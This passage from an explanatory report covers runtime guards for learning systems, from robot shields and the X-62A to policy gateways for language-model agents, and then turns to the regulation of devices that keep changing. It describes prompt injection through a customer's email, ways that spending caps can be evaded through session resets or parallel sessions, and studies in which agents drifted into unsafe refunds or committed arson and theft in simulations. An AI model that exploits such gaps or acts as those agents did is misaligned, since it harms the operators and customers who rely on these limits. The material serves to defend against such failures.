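2. Mark the forbidden states as unsafe.
3. Also mark any state in which every action has at least one possible result that is already marked.
4. Repeat step 3 until it marks nothing new. Call the set of unmarked states W.
5. In each state of W, permit exactly those actions whose possible results all lie in W.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1 litres a second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it could lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. The unsafe choice comes seconds before the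 tank overflows, and repeating step 3 extends the restriction back to that choice.

The safety proof is the same invariant argument as for the robot. The system starts in W. In every state of W, the shield permits at least one action, and every permitted action leads only to states in W. So the system never leaves W, which contains no forbidden state. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses among permitted actions, so it covers the random policy at the start of training, the finished one, every version in between and even a policy substituted by an attacker, provided that the attacker cannot reach the shield. The weights can change by any amount, and there is no error budget that a long series of updates could use up.

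Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some world consistent with the model.

### Shields in simulation and on a real robot

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In one, a car learned to drive clockwise round a block. The shield took 2 seconds to compute and received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shielded learner obeyed two rules about oxygen and surfacing and scored as well as an unshielded one. The learner worked from screen images, but the shield read the game's internal state, so the test left out the problem of perception.

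*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) tests a Simplex-style system on a real four-legged robot that is still learning to walk safely. The guard takes over at a boundary well inside the safety limits, because sensors, computers and motors all take time to react. It updates its model of the robot's motion from the latest sensor reading, calculates a control rule that brings the robot back inside the boundary, then returns control to the learner. The learner also trains on recordings of these rescues, and uses more of them when the robot is close to its limits.

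The team trained the policy in a simulator at 0.6 m/s and then ran the robot at 0.35 m/s. The guarded policy stayed safe, even when people kicked or pushed the robot or dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back, while a rival policy that had trained in the simulator and had no guard did not. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the team switched the guard off, and the robot still stayed safe.

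Twenty episodes last only five minutes in total. By the rule of three, five minutes without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one every 100 seconds. Confidence in this system therefore has to come mainly from its theorem, which assumes that the error in the guard's model stays within a known bound.

The team also compared several systems in a simulation of rough, icy ground. The robot fell with one earlier guard design and hit something with another. Mao and colleagues' guard finished the course in 55.5 seconds on its own. Adding the learner cut the time to 45.3 seconds and energy use by 19%, and such gains are the reason for having a learner. The comparison gives one outcome per system, so it does not show how often each would fail.

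### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. It has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Air Current reports that engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when machine-learned software pilots began flying the aircraft in 2022. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every one of these test flights was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

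In December 2022, learned agents flew the aircraft 12 times, and engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, one team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official credited the safety trips for this speed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports a total of 21 flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software up to September 2023. The last flights included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

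The managers of Deep Space 1 had refused a single patch because they thought it hadn't been tested enough. On the X-62A, the safety argument did not depend on the software that was changing, but some testing was still necessary. Integration and ground tests took three months for a 2026 campaign in which an agent used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

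The X-62A is evidence for the Simplex arrangement but not for mathematical proof. The Defense Department described its methods as "in advance of formal verification methods". Most of the confidence in the safety trips comes from decades of earlier flying, because twenty-one flights without a loss support only an upper limit of about one loss in seven flights. Limits on the aircraft's motion also don't cover rules about which airspace an agent may enter or when it has a clear line of fire. The team trained and tested the agents to follow such rules. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school tested additional safety rules to keep agents within limits that users set.

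DARPA (2026) describes standard F-16s, now flying with AI agents, in which the baseline is partly the pilot, who can flip a switch between human and AI control. A drone with nobody on board needs a baseline that can complete the flight and land, which is much harder to verify than one that levels the wings.

### When the guard's model is wrong

Because the guarantee does not depend on the policy, an error in the guard's model can affect every policy. If the delivery robot's brakes are worn, the guard steps in too late and fails, just as the original proof did. A cautious policy might brake earlier on its own, but a policy rewarded for speed tends to drive right up to the guard's limit, where safety depends entirely on the model. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge that physical failures can change how a machine moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work.

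Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model, which they argue is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the surroundings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically. However, the tool works from simulated grid worlds, where the program already contains all the rules, and no such program exists for a real place like a hospital corridor.

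Nathan Fulton and André Platzer proposed two answers. In a 2018 paper, the learner chooses only among actions that a proof permits, while a ModelPlex-style monitor compares the real system with the model. The proof applies as long as the two agree. When they disagree, the learner abandons its task and tries to return to conditions that the model covers. Safety is not guaranteed during that attempt, but keeping to the permitted actions would not guarantee it either, because the proof relies on a model that observation has just contradicted.

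Their 2019 paper starts with several models, since engineers may not know which one fits. The guard permits an action only if it is safe under every model that observations have not yet ruled out. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers consider braking rates of 1 and 2 m/s² possible. At first, when moving at 2 m/s, the robot may accelerate only with at least 2.41 m of clearance, the distance that the weaker brakes require. A test stop in an empty corridor then shows a rate of 2 m/s², which rules out the weaker model, and the requirement drops to 1.31 m. On ice, where the true rate might be 0.5 m/s², both models are wrong, and the guard's distances are too short until the robot brakes and measures the lower rate. Wear creates a different problem for a robot that runs for years, because a model that was ruled out earlier can become true. The engineers would have to restore the weaker model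 from time to time and repeat the test stop.

Other guards update their own model. Mao and colleagues built one that does so every time it takes over. An additional mechanism estimates the remaining error and corrects for it when the error exceeds the assumed bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a guard that learns a statistical model of the system's motion.

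A guard that learns is no longer fixed, and its updates can be wrong. Capping its learned braking rate at a verified value, as before, keeps those updates from shortening the safety margin. However, one unusually slippery week could still leave the robot overcautious until someone resets the estimate.

### What the sensors miss

A guard relies on its sensor readings, which may be wrong. If the robot's distance readings may be off by up to 0.1 m, the guard can subtract 0.1 m from each one, so that it requires a reading of 1.41 m instead of 1.31 m. This works for noise with a known bound, but not if the sensor misses a glass door completely, because the guard then receives the reading for an empty corridor and permits full speed.

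Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put a Simplex layer at the base of their plan for such systems. They warn that sensor noise, hidden objects and unfamiliar conditions inevitably affect the description of the world that later checks use. They want perception components to report "unknown" when unsure, so that the rest of the system can react. The robot's guard could then treat an unknown area as occupied, though the robot would stop more often.

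*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the arrangement to perception and lets the learned part and the safety part cooperate. For the delivery robot, a range sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface could back up a camera network that tries to recognise objects. The range sensor needs no training and can't mistake a person for a poster, but it may also miss the glass door. It adds protection only where it works and the camera network fails.

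### Safe but unable to do the job

A guard permits only what its engineers could prove safe, which may be much less than what is safe. The table shows results from three simulated tasks.

| Task | Guard | Unsafe outcomes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm near obstacles and hands | No | 71.1% of attempts | 6.7% of attempts |
| Robot arm near obstacles and hands | Yes | 22.7% of attempts | 14.6% of attempts |
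| Robots carrying a load together | No | 127.5 collision steps per 1,000 | 67.3% of attempts |
| Robots carrying a load together | Yes | 1.9 collision steps per 1,000 | 59.3% of attempts |
| Robots carrying a load together | Yes, with improved training | 0.5 collision steps per 1,000 | 71.0% of attempts |
| Balancing a pole | No, but training discourages failure | 18.9% of runs | score of 171 |
| Balancing a pole | Yes | none | score of 31 |

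The robot-arm figures come from *CarryOn* (2026), where success means finishing the task without a violation. With the guard, about 63% of attempts left the task unfinished but caused no violation, up from about 22% without it. Most of the violations that the guard prevented therefore became harmless failures. The load-carrying figures come from *SAGE* (2026), whose guard relies on predictions of how things will move, so a few collisions remain.

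The guard with the learned statistical model, which produced the pole-balancing results, was also tested on a simulated one-legged robot that earned points for staying upright and for moving forward. The guard intervened at every step. The robot never fell, but it earned only the points for staying upright. The paper concludes that performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the set of states that engineers could verify.

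Calculating that set exactly becomes impractical for complicated machines. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that the standard method can handle only about six continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds. Neural networks can approximate the set for larger systems, and in the paper's experiments they greatly reduced safety violations, but they came with no proof of safety. For a simulated car, the paper uses a simpler method, in which the guard checks whether the baseline could still stop the car after a proposed action. If it could, the action is safe, because a stopped car in that simulation stays safe. This method needs a safe resting state, which a walking robot or an aircraft doesn't have.

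Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the verified region for path-following wheeled robots. They prepare several baseline controllers in advance. While the robot runs, the system computes a safe region for the current situation and chooses among the baselines, which gives the unverified controller more freedom. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults.

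Some guards allow a small risk instead. On a slippery floor almost any step could end badly, so a shield that required safety in every possible outcome might forbid all movement. The toolkit for grid worlds therefore lets users set a threshold for the probability of disaster. Users need to choose it carefully for a system that runs for a long time, because the risk accumulates. If each decision carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is about 63%, and a robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 in about 17 minutes.

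### Learning to depend on the guard

If the guard silently replaces every unsafe action and the learner collects the reward, the learner has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the guard then has to stay on after training. In simulation, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that policies trained behind a guard did well while it was active and much worse without it. When the training also included a reward for safe behaviour, the policy reached its goal without the guard.

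*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends keeping the same guard in training and in service, so that the learner experiences the overrides and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. The policy's dependence on the guard then does little harm until the guard changes. If the delivery robot's engineers lower the assumed braking rate from 2 to 1.5 m/s², the guard intervenes at 1.68 m when the robot is moving at 2 m/s, and a policy that had learned to speed up until 1.31 m will trigger it constantly. The robot is still safe, but its policy needs retraining before it is useful again.

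A guard of this kind also can't ensure that a task gets done. It enforces a rule that something bad never happens, and any violation of such a rule occurs at a definite moment, so the guard can intervene before then. It can't enforce "the parcel arrives eventually" in this way, because there is no moment at which the robot has definitely broken that rule. If the policy keeps trying to drive through a parked trolley, the guard will stop the robot every time, and the parcel will never arrive.

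A deadline, such as "the parcel arrives within ten minutes", can be broken at a definite moment, but a guard can enforce it only if the baseline can make the delivery. Sha's sorting system meets that condition because the slow sorter always finishes the list, so the whole system has a proven minimum level of performance. The delivery robot's baseline only brakes, so to prove that the parcel arrives, engineers would need a verified controller that can navigate to the destination and an assumption that people will eventually move out of its path.

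## What can be guaranteed about language-model agents that run for days?

A language-model agent resembles a guarded robot: a neural network that nobody has verified proposes actions, and ordinary software carries them out. Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He is an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A tool is any program the agent can call, for example to read a file, search the web or refund a customer. The loop works like this:

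1. A program called the harness assembles a text containing the goal, a list of tools, a record of the work so far and often notes saved from earlier runs.
2. The model reads this text and replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, such as a $400 refund on a particular order.
3. The harness calls the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model replies that the job is finished.

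The model only produces text, so the agent affects the world only in step 3.

Nobody can yet prove much that is useful about step 2. Verifiers struggle to show that tiny changes to the input leave GPT-2's next word unchanged, and current agents use far larger models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, calls it currently impractical to verify a whole pipeline that contains a large language model. A faster verifier would still need a specification. The ACAS Xu networks had five numerical inputs with known ranges, but an agent can receive any text, and "refund the customers who deserve it" has no precise definition over all possible texts. Some of those texts come from attackers. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so an instruction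 hidden in a customer's email may redirect the agent. It advises engineers to treat the model as untrusted.

### How errors add up

Suppose that each step goes wrong with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. The probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

When Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, launched a product called Greenlight in December 2026, he used the example of an agent that must complete 1,000 steps and gets one step in 1,000 wrong on average. ITWeb quotes him as putting its chance of finishing without a mistake at about 35%. At the same error rate, an agent that makes a call every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, would get through a day without a mistake about once in 5,700 attempts. To complete 1,000 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, an agent would need an error rate of one in 100,000.

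The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the job, which is often too pessimistic. A coding agent that runs its tests can find and repair mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.01% and the success rate rises to about 90%. Errors also may not be independent, since a false note saved at step 50 may cause errors in every later step that relies on it. The 37% therefore illustrates how quickly small error rates add up. The real figure depends on how many errors the agent can undo, and some, such as a refund paid by mistake, may be impossible to reverse.

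### Rules on tool calls

Engineers can put a guard between the model and the tools, as in the Simplex designs. AWS sells such a gateway, which checks each call against rules written in the Cedar language. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. Brooker gives an example rule that lets a customer-service agent issue refunds below $500. The agent runs in an environment that can send network traffic only to the gateway, so it has no other way to reach the tools.

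Greenlight helps companies to write such rules. AWS has released it as a preview, and Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the procedure:

1. A team decides which tools and network destinations the agent may reach.
2. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as operating procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
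3. Automated reasoning, which is software that works out what follows logically from a set of rules, flags rules that conflict and routes to resources the agent should not reach.
4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight installs the approved rules in the gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both sit outside the agent, which cannot edit them.

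The translation in step 2 can lose meaning. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how an earlier tool for the same gateway handles this step. The tool splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that the policy language cannot express, and translates the rest. A compiler then checks each translation and returns any errors for another attempt.

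One of AWS's examples is a bank's rule that agents may issue refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC and only up to $2,500. The translated rule compares the clock with the two times and the refund tool's "amount" input with 2,500. The compiler can confirm that the tool has an input of that name, but not whether the amount is in dollars or cents. If it is in cents, the rule caps refunds at $25. AWS tells users to check the units and says that validation does not confirm that a rule matches what its author meant. Garman's claim that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" is therefore true at most of the translated rule, not of the translation.

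The tool does not turn other requirements into rules. It sets aside "Act in the customer's best financial interest" because the requirement does not refer to any particular call. It also sets aside a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays, because the policy language has no calendar.

### Searching for a counterexample

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so software can turn any Cedar rule into a logical formula. A solver then searches for a request that makes the formula true. In AWS's example, a shop allows bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited editions. Someone narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This allows discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, even though the added condition looks stricter.

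Let q be the quantity, and let L mean that the order contains limited-edition products. To compare the two versions, the solver looks for an order that the new rule allows and the old one refused:

q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200) ∧ ¬(q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L).

This simplifies to L with q between 50 and 200, and AWS's analysis gives an order of 73 limited-edition items as an example. A search for orders that the old version allows and the new one refuses finds none, so the change only loosens the rule. A tester who tried an order of 300 limited-edition items would have seen both versions refuse it and might have concluded that nothing had changed.

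The same kind of search finds rules that can never permit anything, such as one requiring a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It also finds rules that another rule overrides. For example, a rule permitting refunds under $100 to gold members has no effect if another forbids them all refunds under $500. According to AWS, the reasoning can also return an undecided result, which is safer than a guess.

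Verifying a new set of Cedar rules takes little work, unlike verifying a new neural network. Before they install the new set, engineers can compare it with the old one on every possible call.

### Ten refunds of $400

An agent can issue ten $400 refunds, totaling $4,000, without breaking Brooker's rule. Cedar cannot limit the total because it evaluates each request independently of earlier ones.

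In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. It uses part of metric first-order temporal logic, a logic for statements about past events, the time between them and the data in them. Simpler past-time logics handle only true-or-false statements, and *SoK* notes that they cannot add up numbers.

A Dogwood rule could forbid a refund if the total requested in the last 24 hours, including the current request, exceeds $1,000. If an agent requests three $400 refunds within that period, the gateway allows the first two and blocks the third because it would bring the total to $1,200.

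Changing one word in such a rule can change what it allows. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the gateway allows all three because none has been completed when it checks, and the agent moves $6,000. The gateway denies the third transfer if the rule adds up requested transfers instead. The error resembles Remote Agent's deadlock, since in both cases something happens between a check and the event that the check depends on.

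Counting requests can also lock an agent out for another day. AWS says that the gateway counts even the attempts it has denied, so an agent that keeps retrying its third refund keeps raising its total.

A limit on the total also depends on where the gateway keeps the history. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each history belongs to a session, and that the caller supplies the session's identifying number. This leaves several ways for the total to go wrong in a long run:

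- If the harness crashes and restarts under a new session number, the count starts again at zero and the agent can pay out another $800.
- If an administrator adds or changes any history rule, the service ends all open sessions, and the next ones begin with an empty history. Lowering the cap at noon therefore gives the agent a fresh allowance for the afternoon.
- No rule can look back more than 24 hours. At $800 a day, an agent could pay out $24,000 in 30 days without breaking the rule.
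- No rule can add up the refunds of several sessions running side by side.

AWS warns in *Authoring temporal policies* that a limit on the number of calls "is not a security control against a determined caller".

Engineers who need a firm limit therefore have to keep the refund total somewhere that survives a restart, such as the payment service's database, and have that service refuse refunds above the limit. If the service records each refund before paying it, a crash between the two steps leaves the recorded total too high, and some of the allowance goes unused. If it pays first, a crash may leave the recorded total too low, and the agent can overspend. InfoQ lists further requirements from Dogwood's instructions, including trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage.

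Rules over history also lack the formal analysis available for Cedar rules. When AWS released Dogwood, it said its analysis tools could not handle these rules, and that this was why it had made Dogwood a separate language. Engineers can compare two versions of the $500 cap over every possible call, but they have to check a daily cap, which matters more for an agent that runs for days, by reading it and trying examples.

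### What the proof covers

If the gateway works as designed, it blocks every tool call that breaks a rule, whatever the model proposes or an attacker has written to the model. This is an invariant, so it holds for a run of any length. It depends on the policy engine working correctly, the network controls keeping the agent behind the gateway, and the tools doing only what their descriptions say.

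The guarantee also depends on the data in each call. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model supplies that date. If the model gives last week's date for an order from last year, the rule permits the refund, and only a check inside the refund tool could stop it. Information from the customer's login is safer because the model cannot alter it. A history rule can also help. One AWS example allows transfers only to an account that a lookup tool returned earlier in the session, and a similar rule could require the order date to match an earlier lookup.

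A correct rule with correct data can still permit foolish behaviour. Brooker proposes a rule that lets an agent issue only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. People can then calculate the largest possible loss, whatever tricks an attacker uses. But that loss is the total price of all orders, because the agent could refund every one without breaking the rule.

Like the delivery robot's guard, the rules cannot ensure that the job gets done. AWS plans to let Dogwood rules state that something must eventually happen, such as every approved refund being paid, but the gateway could still only allow or deny calls.

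Garman presented Greenlight as the answer to his 35% figure, and TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that agents using it "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". A rule improves the success rate only when an error breaks it and the agent recovers after the refusal. If this happened with 80% of errors, the error rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.02% per step, and a 1,000-step task would succeed about 82% of the time. A company can rely on Greenlight to limit what an agent may spend or which records it may open, but nobody wrote rules for the remaining errors, so the company still needs tests to find out how often the agent does the work correctly.

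### Checks built by researchers

*Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) introduced AgentSpec, which works similarly but offers a wider choice of responses. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, when the agent starts a financial transaction (trigger) above some amount (condition), the system asks the user to confirm it (action). A rule can instead prompt the model to reconsider, which may help but leaves the decision to the component that the rule was supposed to check.

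According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), rules that block calls take milliseconds each to evaluate, so even 50 would add only a fraction of a second to a call. The survey finds that AgentSpec and similar monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a few. It also finds that no current system reliably connects safe individual actions with a safely completed task.

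Checking an agent's tool calls has a less predictable effect on its work. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) compared an agent that calls tools directly, one that plans first, and a planning agent whose calls must pass a policy check. It found a persistent gap between safety and capability. When a check blocks a call, the agent has to find another plan. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a case where checks raised the success rate. These were short pieces of Python code that examined a call's inputs and the database, and they blocked calls that would have corrupted the database without an error message and made the task impossible to finish. Blocking a call seems to help when the call was a mistake and to do harm when the agent has no permitted way to reach its goal.

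*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most defences in use judge one call at a time. A planted instruction can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of ordinary calls, such as reading the inbox, opening a customer's file and sending an email. The paper therefore tests whether a monitor for the same family of logic as Dogwood's can detect such sequences in existing security benchmarks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) also distinguishes systems such as Progent, whose rules apply to single calls, from systems such as Agent-C, whose rules apply to the order of calls.

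### Changes without new weights

An agent that runs for days usually saves notes, and often skills, which are procedures or small programs it wrote for reuse. The harness adds them to the text the model reads, so they change the model's behavior even though its weights stay the same. Suppose a customer-service agent notes that customers who got an immediate refund left good ratings. It reads the note before each later decision and starts refunding people who only had a question. Every refund is below $500, so the gateway allows them all until they reach the daily cap.

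*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found both this kind of shortcut, in which an agent copies whatever accompanied success in its memory, and a general decline in safety as memories accumulate. Several models took unsafe actions when they had a memory of past experiences, and none did without it. In part of the work, the researchers wrote those experiences by hand, so the results show what a memory can do to an agent but are weaker evidence of how often ordinary use produces such a memory. In one experiment, the agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a 50-round test would have missed the collapse.

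A longer experiment used only harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B did web tasks for more than 800 steps and reused its own experience. Researchers periodically ran it on a separate set of tests, where its rate of unsafe behavior rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. The paper calls this a gradual, compounding shift, but the rise is small for an agent that failed about half the tests at the start. If each measurement used 2,000 test cases, chance alone could move the rate by about two points in either direction. That the rate stayed higher is better evidence of a shift than the size of the rise.

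*SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier studies for relying on short tests and on benchmarks not designed for agents that change. It follows agents over long runs as they revise their memory, skills and instruction files, and tries to separate failures caused by these revisions from those the agents would have had anyway.

The most dramatic results come from Emergence, a company that sells agent systems to businesses and argues for adding a safety layer based on formal verification, so it has an interest in the outcome. It put ten agents into each of five simulated worlds for 15 days, with more than 120 tools and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Verdict reports what happened:

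| Model behind the agents | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No recorded violence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 crimes; all ten agents dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts |
| GPT-5-mini | No functioning society |
| A mixture | Claude-based agents committed theft and intimidation |

Each world was run only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. The results are also better evidence of differences between models than of drift, because the Grok world collapsed within days. The last row is the most useful for engineers because it suggests that testing a model alone may not predict how it behaves among others. Emergence's chief executive concludes that no amount of safeguards inside the models will keep such agents predictable. The rules in these worlds were instructions that agents could break. A gateway that denied every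 call to start a fire would have prevented the arsons, but it would not have helped the GPT-5-mini agents run a town.

Engineers can test for drift by running the same cases every day on the agent and on a copy with empty memory. If the agent does worse than the copy, they can restore an earlier version of its memory. However, reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 52% to 55% takes more than 4,000 cases for each.

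Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes continuously estimating the probability of failure from the agent's inputs and outputs. These estimates are based on past behaviour, so a sudden collapse like the one at round 60 would be over before the estimates reflected it.

Drift can also affect the rules. Once an agent is in service, Greenlight can use records of its recent activity to propose new rules, which people then approve or reject. If the agent has picked up a bad habit, it will look like normal practice in the records, and a proposed rule may permit it. Reviewers can request a comparison that shows whether a new version of a plain Cedar rule would allow more than the old one, but they have to judge rules over history from the wording and examples.

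## What evidence do regulators accept for systems that keep changing?

A company that runs a customer-service agent can decide for itself how much drift to accept. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and some other products need an official approval or a formal safety assessment before they can sell them. Like a proof, that assessment describes the product at one moment. The rules differ in what may change afterwards without a new assessment, and in the evidence they require:

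| Rules | What may change without a new approval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the United States | Whatever a plan authorised with the device allows | Tests that the plan prescribes and the manufacturer runs |
| High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | Changes planned in advance, including learned ones, and unplanned changes that affect neither compliance nor purpose | An assessment before sale, which the provider often carries out itself |
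| Civil aircraft in Europe and the United States | Nothing that the system learns in service | Evidence about a model whose weights no longer change |

### A change plan for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that wants to change a device significantly generally has to apply again. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for software that learns from data, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. As *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains, a plan has three parts:

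- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria for acceptance fixed in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another application, provided each one passes the tests in the protocol.

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, has been through this process. It reads CT scans of the chest and indicates whether a patient probably has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It advises doctors and takes no action itself, so it is a simpler case than a robot. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, some of whom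 work for IMVARIA, describe the update:

1. **The change.** Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If any of the extra information is missing, version 1 makes the assessment alone.
2. **The training.** The company trained the new network on the patient group it had used for version 1. None of those patients were in the test set.
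3. **The test.** Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.
4. **The criteria.** Version 2 had to detect more than 30% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. It also had to be less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on both measures, after allowing for chance.

Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 detected 34. Version 2 correctly cleared 191 of the 217 without it, and version 1 cleared 188. The 95% range for the difference in detection ran from 1.2 percentage points worse for version 2 to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed easily.

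The evidence that version 2 is an improvement is weaker. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Someone tossing a coin would get at least eight of ten right about one time in 18.

The 10-point margin allows some loss of accuracy, and how much can build up over many updates depends on which version each update is compared with. For version 2, the previous version was also the authorised one. If the company compared each later version only with the one before it, small losses could add up, as they can under TRUST. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. The fixed minimum of 30% offers less protection, since version 2 detects about 45% and could get much worse before falling to that level.

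Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the patients from version 1's trial. Reusing them once does little harm, but any long series of updates would need fresh cases or a statistical correction. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018 and come from two American centres, so the test is weak evidence about hospitals' current patients and scanners.

Fibresolve changes in steps, and each version is fixed when hospitals receive it. It does not learn from the patients it assesses there.

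#### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports such plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 170 devices of all kinds with plans up to April 2026, including 34 AI devices for radiology.

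The counts are hard to reconcile. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 AI devices with plans in 2024, and the radiology review found 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. The total of 50 is more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues counted over three years. The FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for nine of the 34 radiology devices, which may explain part of the difference.

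These figures count plans, so they do not show how many devices, if any, learn continuously. A plan may cover only retraining by the manufacturer or support for another type of scanner. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026) that such plans suit changes a manufacturer can foresee but do not accommodate open-ended learning. They add that, in the United States, a plan gives manufacturers only as much flexibility as the regulator will accept.

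Outsiders can see little of the evidence. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 devices, 72% of which had public summaries reporting all four elements the team looked for. But the radiology review found no public summary that described continuous performance monitoring or stated how far performance could fall before the manufacturer had to retrain the device.

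### Planned learning under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as biometric identification, or because it is a safety-related part of a product that already has its own EU rules, such as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that develops it, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This process is called a conformity assessment, and the provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification" to the system.

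Under the AI Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A change therefore needs no new assessment if the provider planned it in the initial assessment, or if it affects neither compliance nor intended purpose.

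The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This wording dates from 2024, and amendments in 2026 changed Article 43 but not the definition of a substantial modification.

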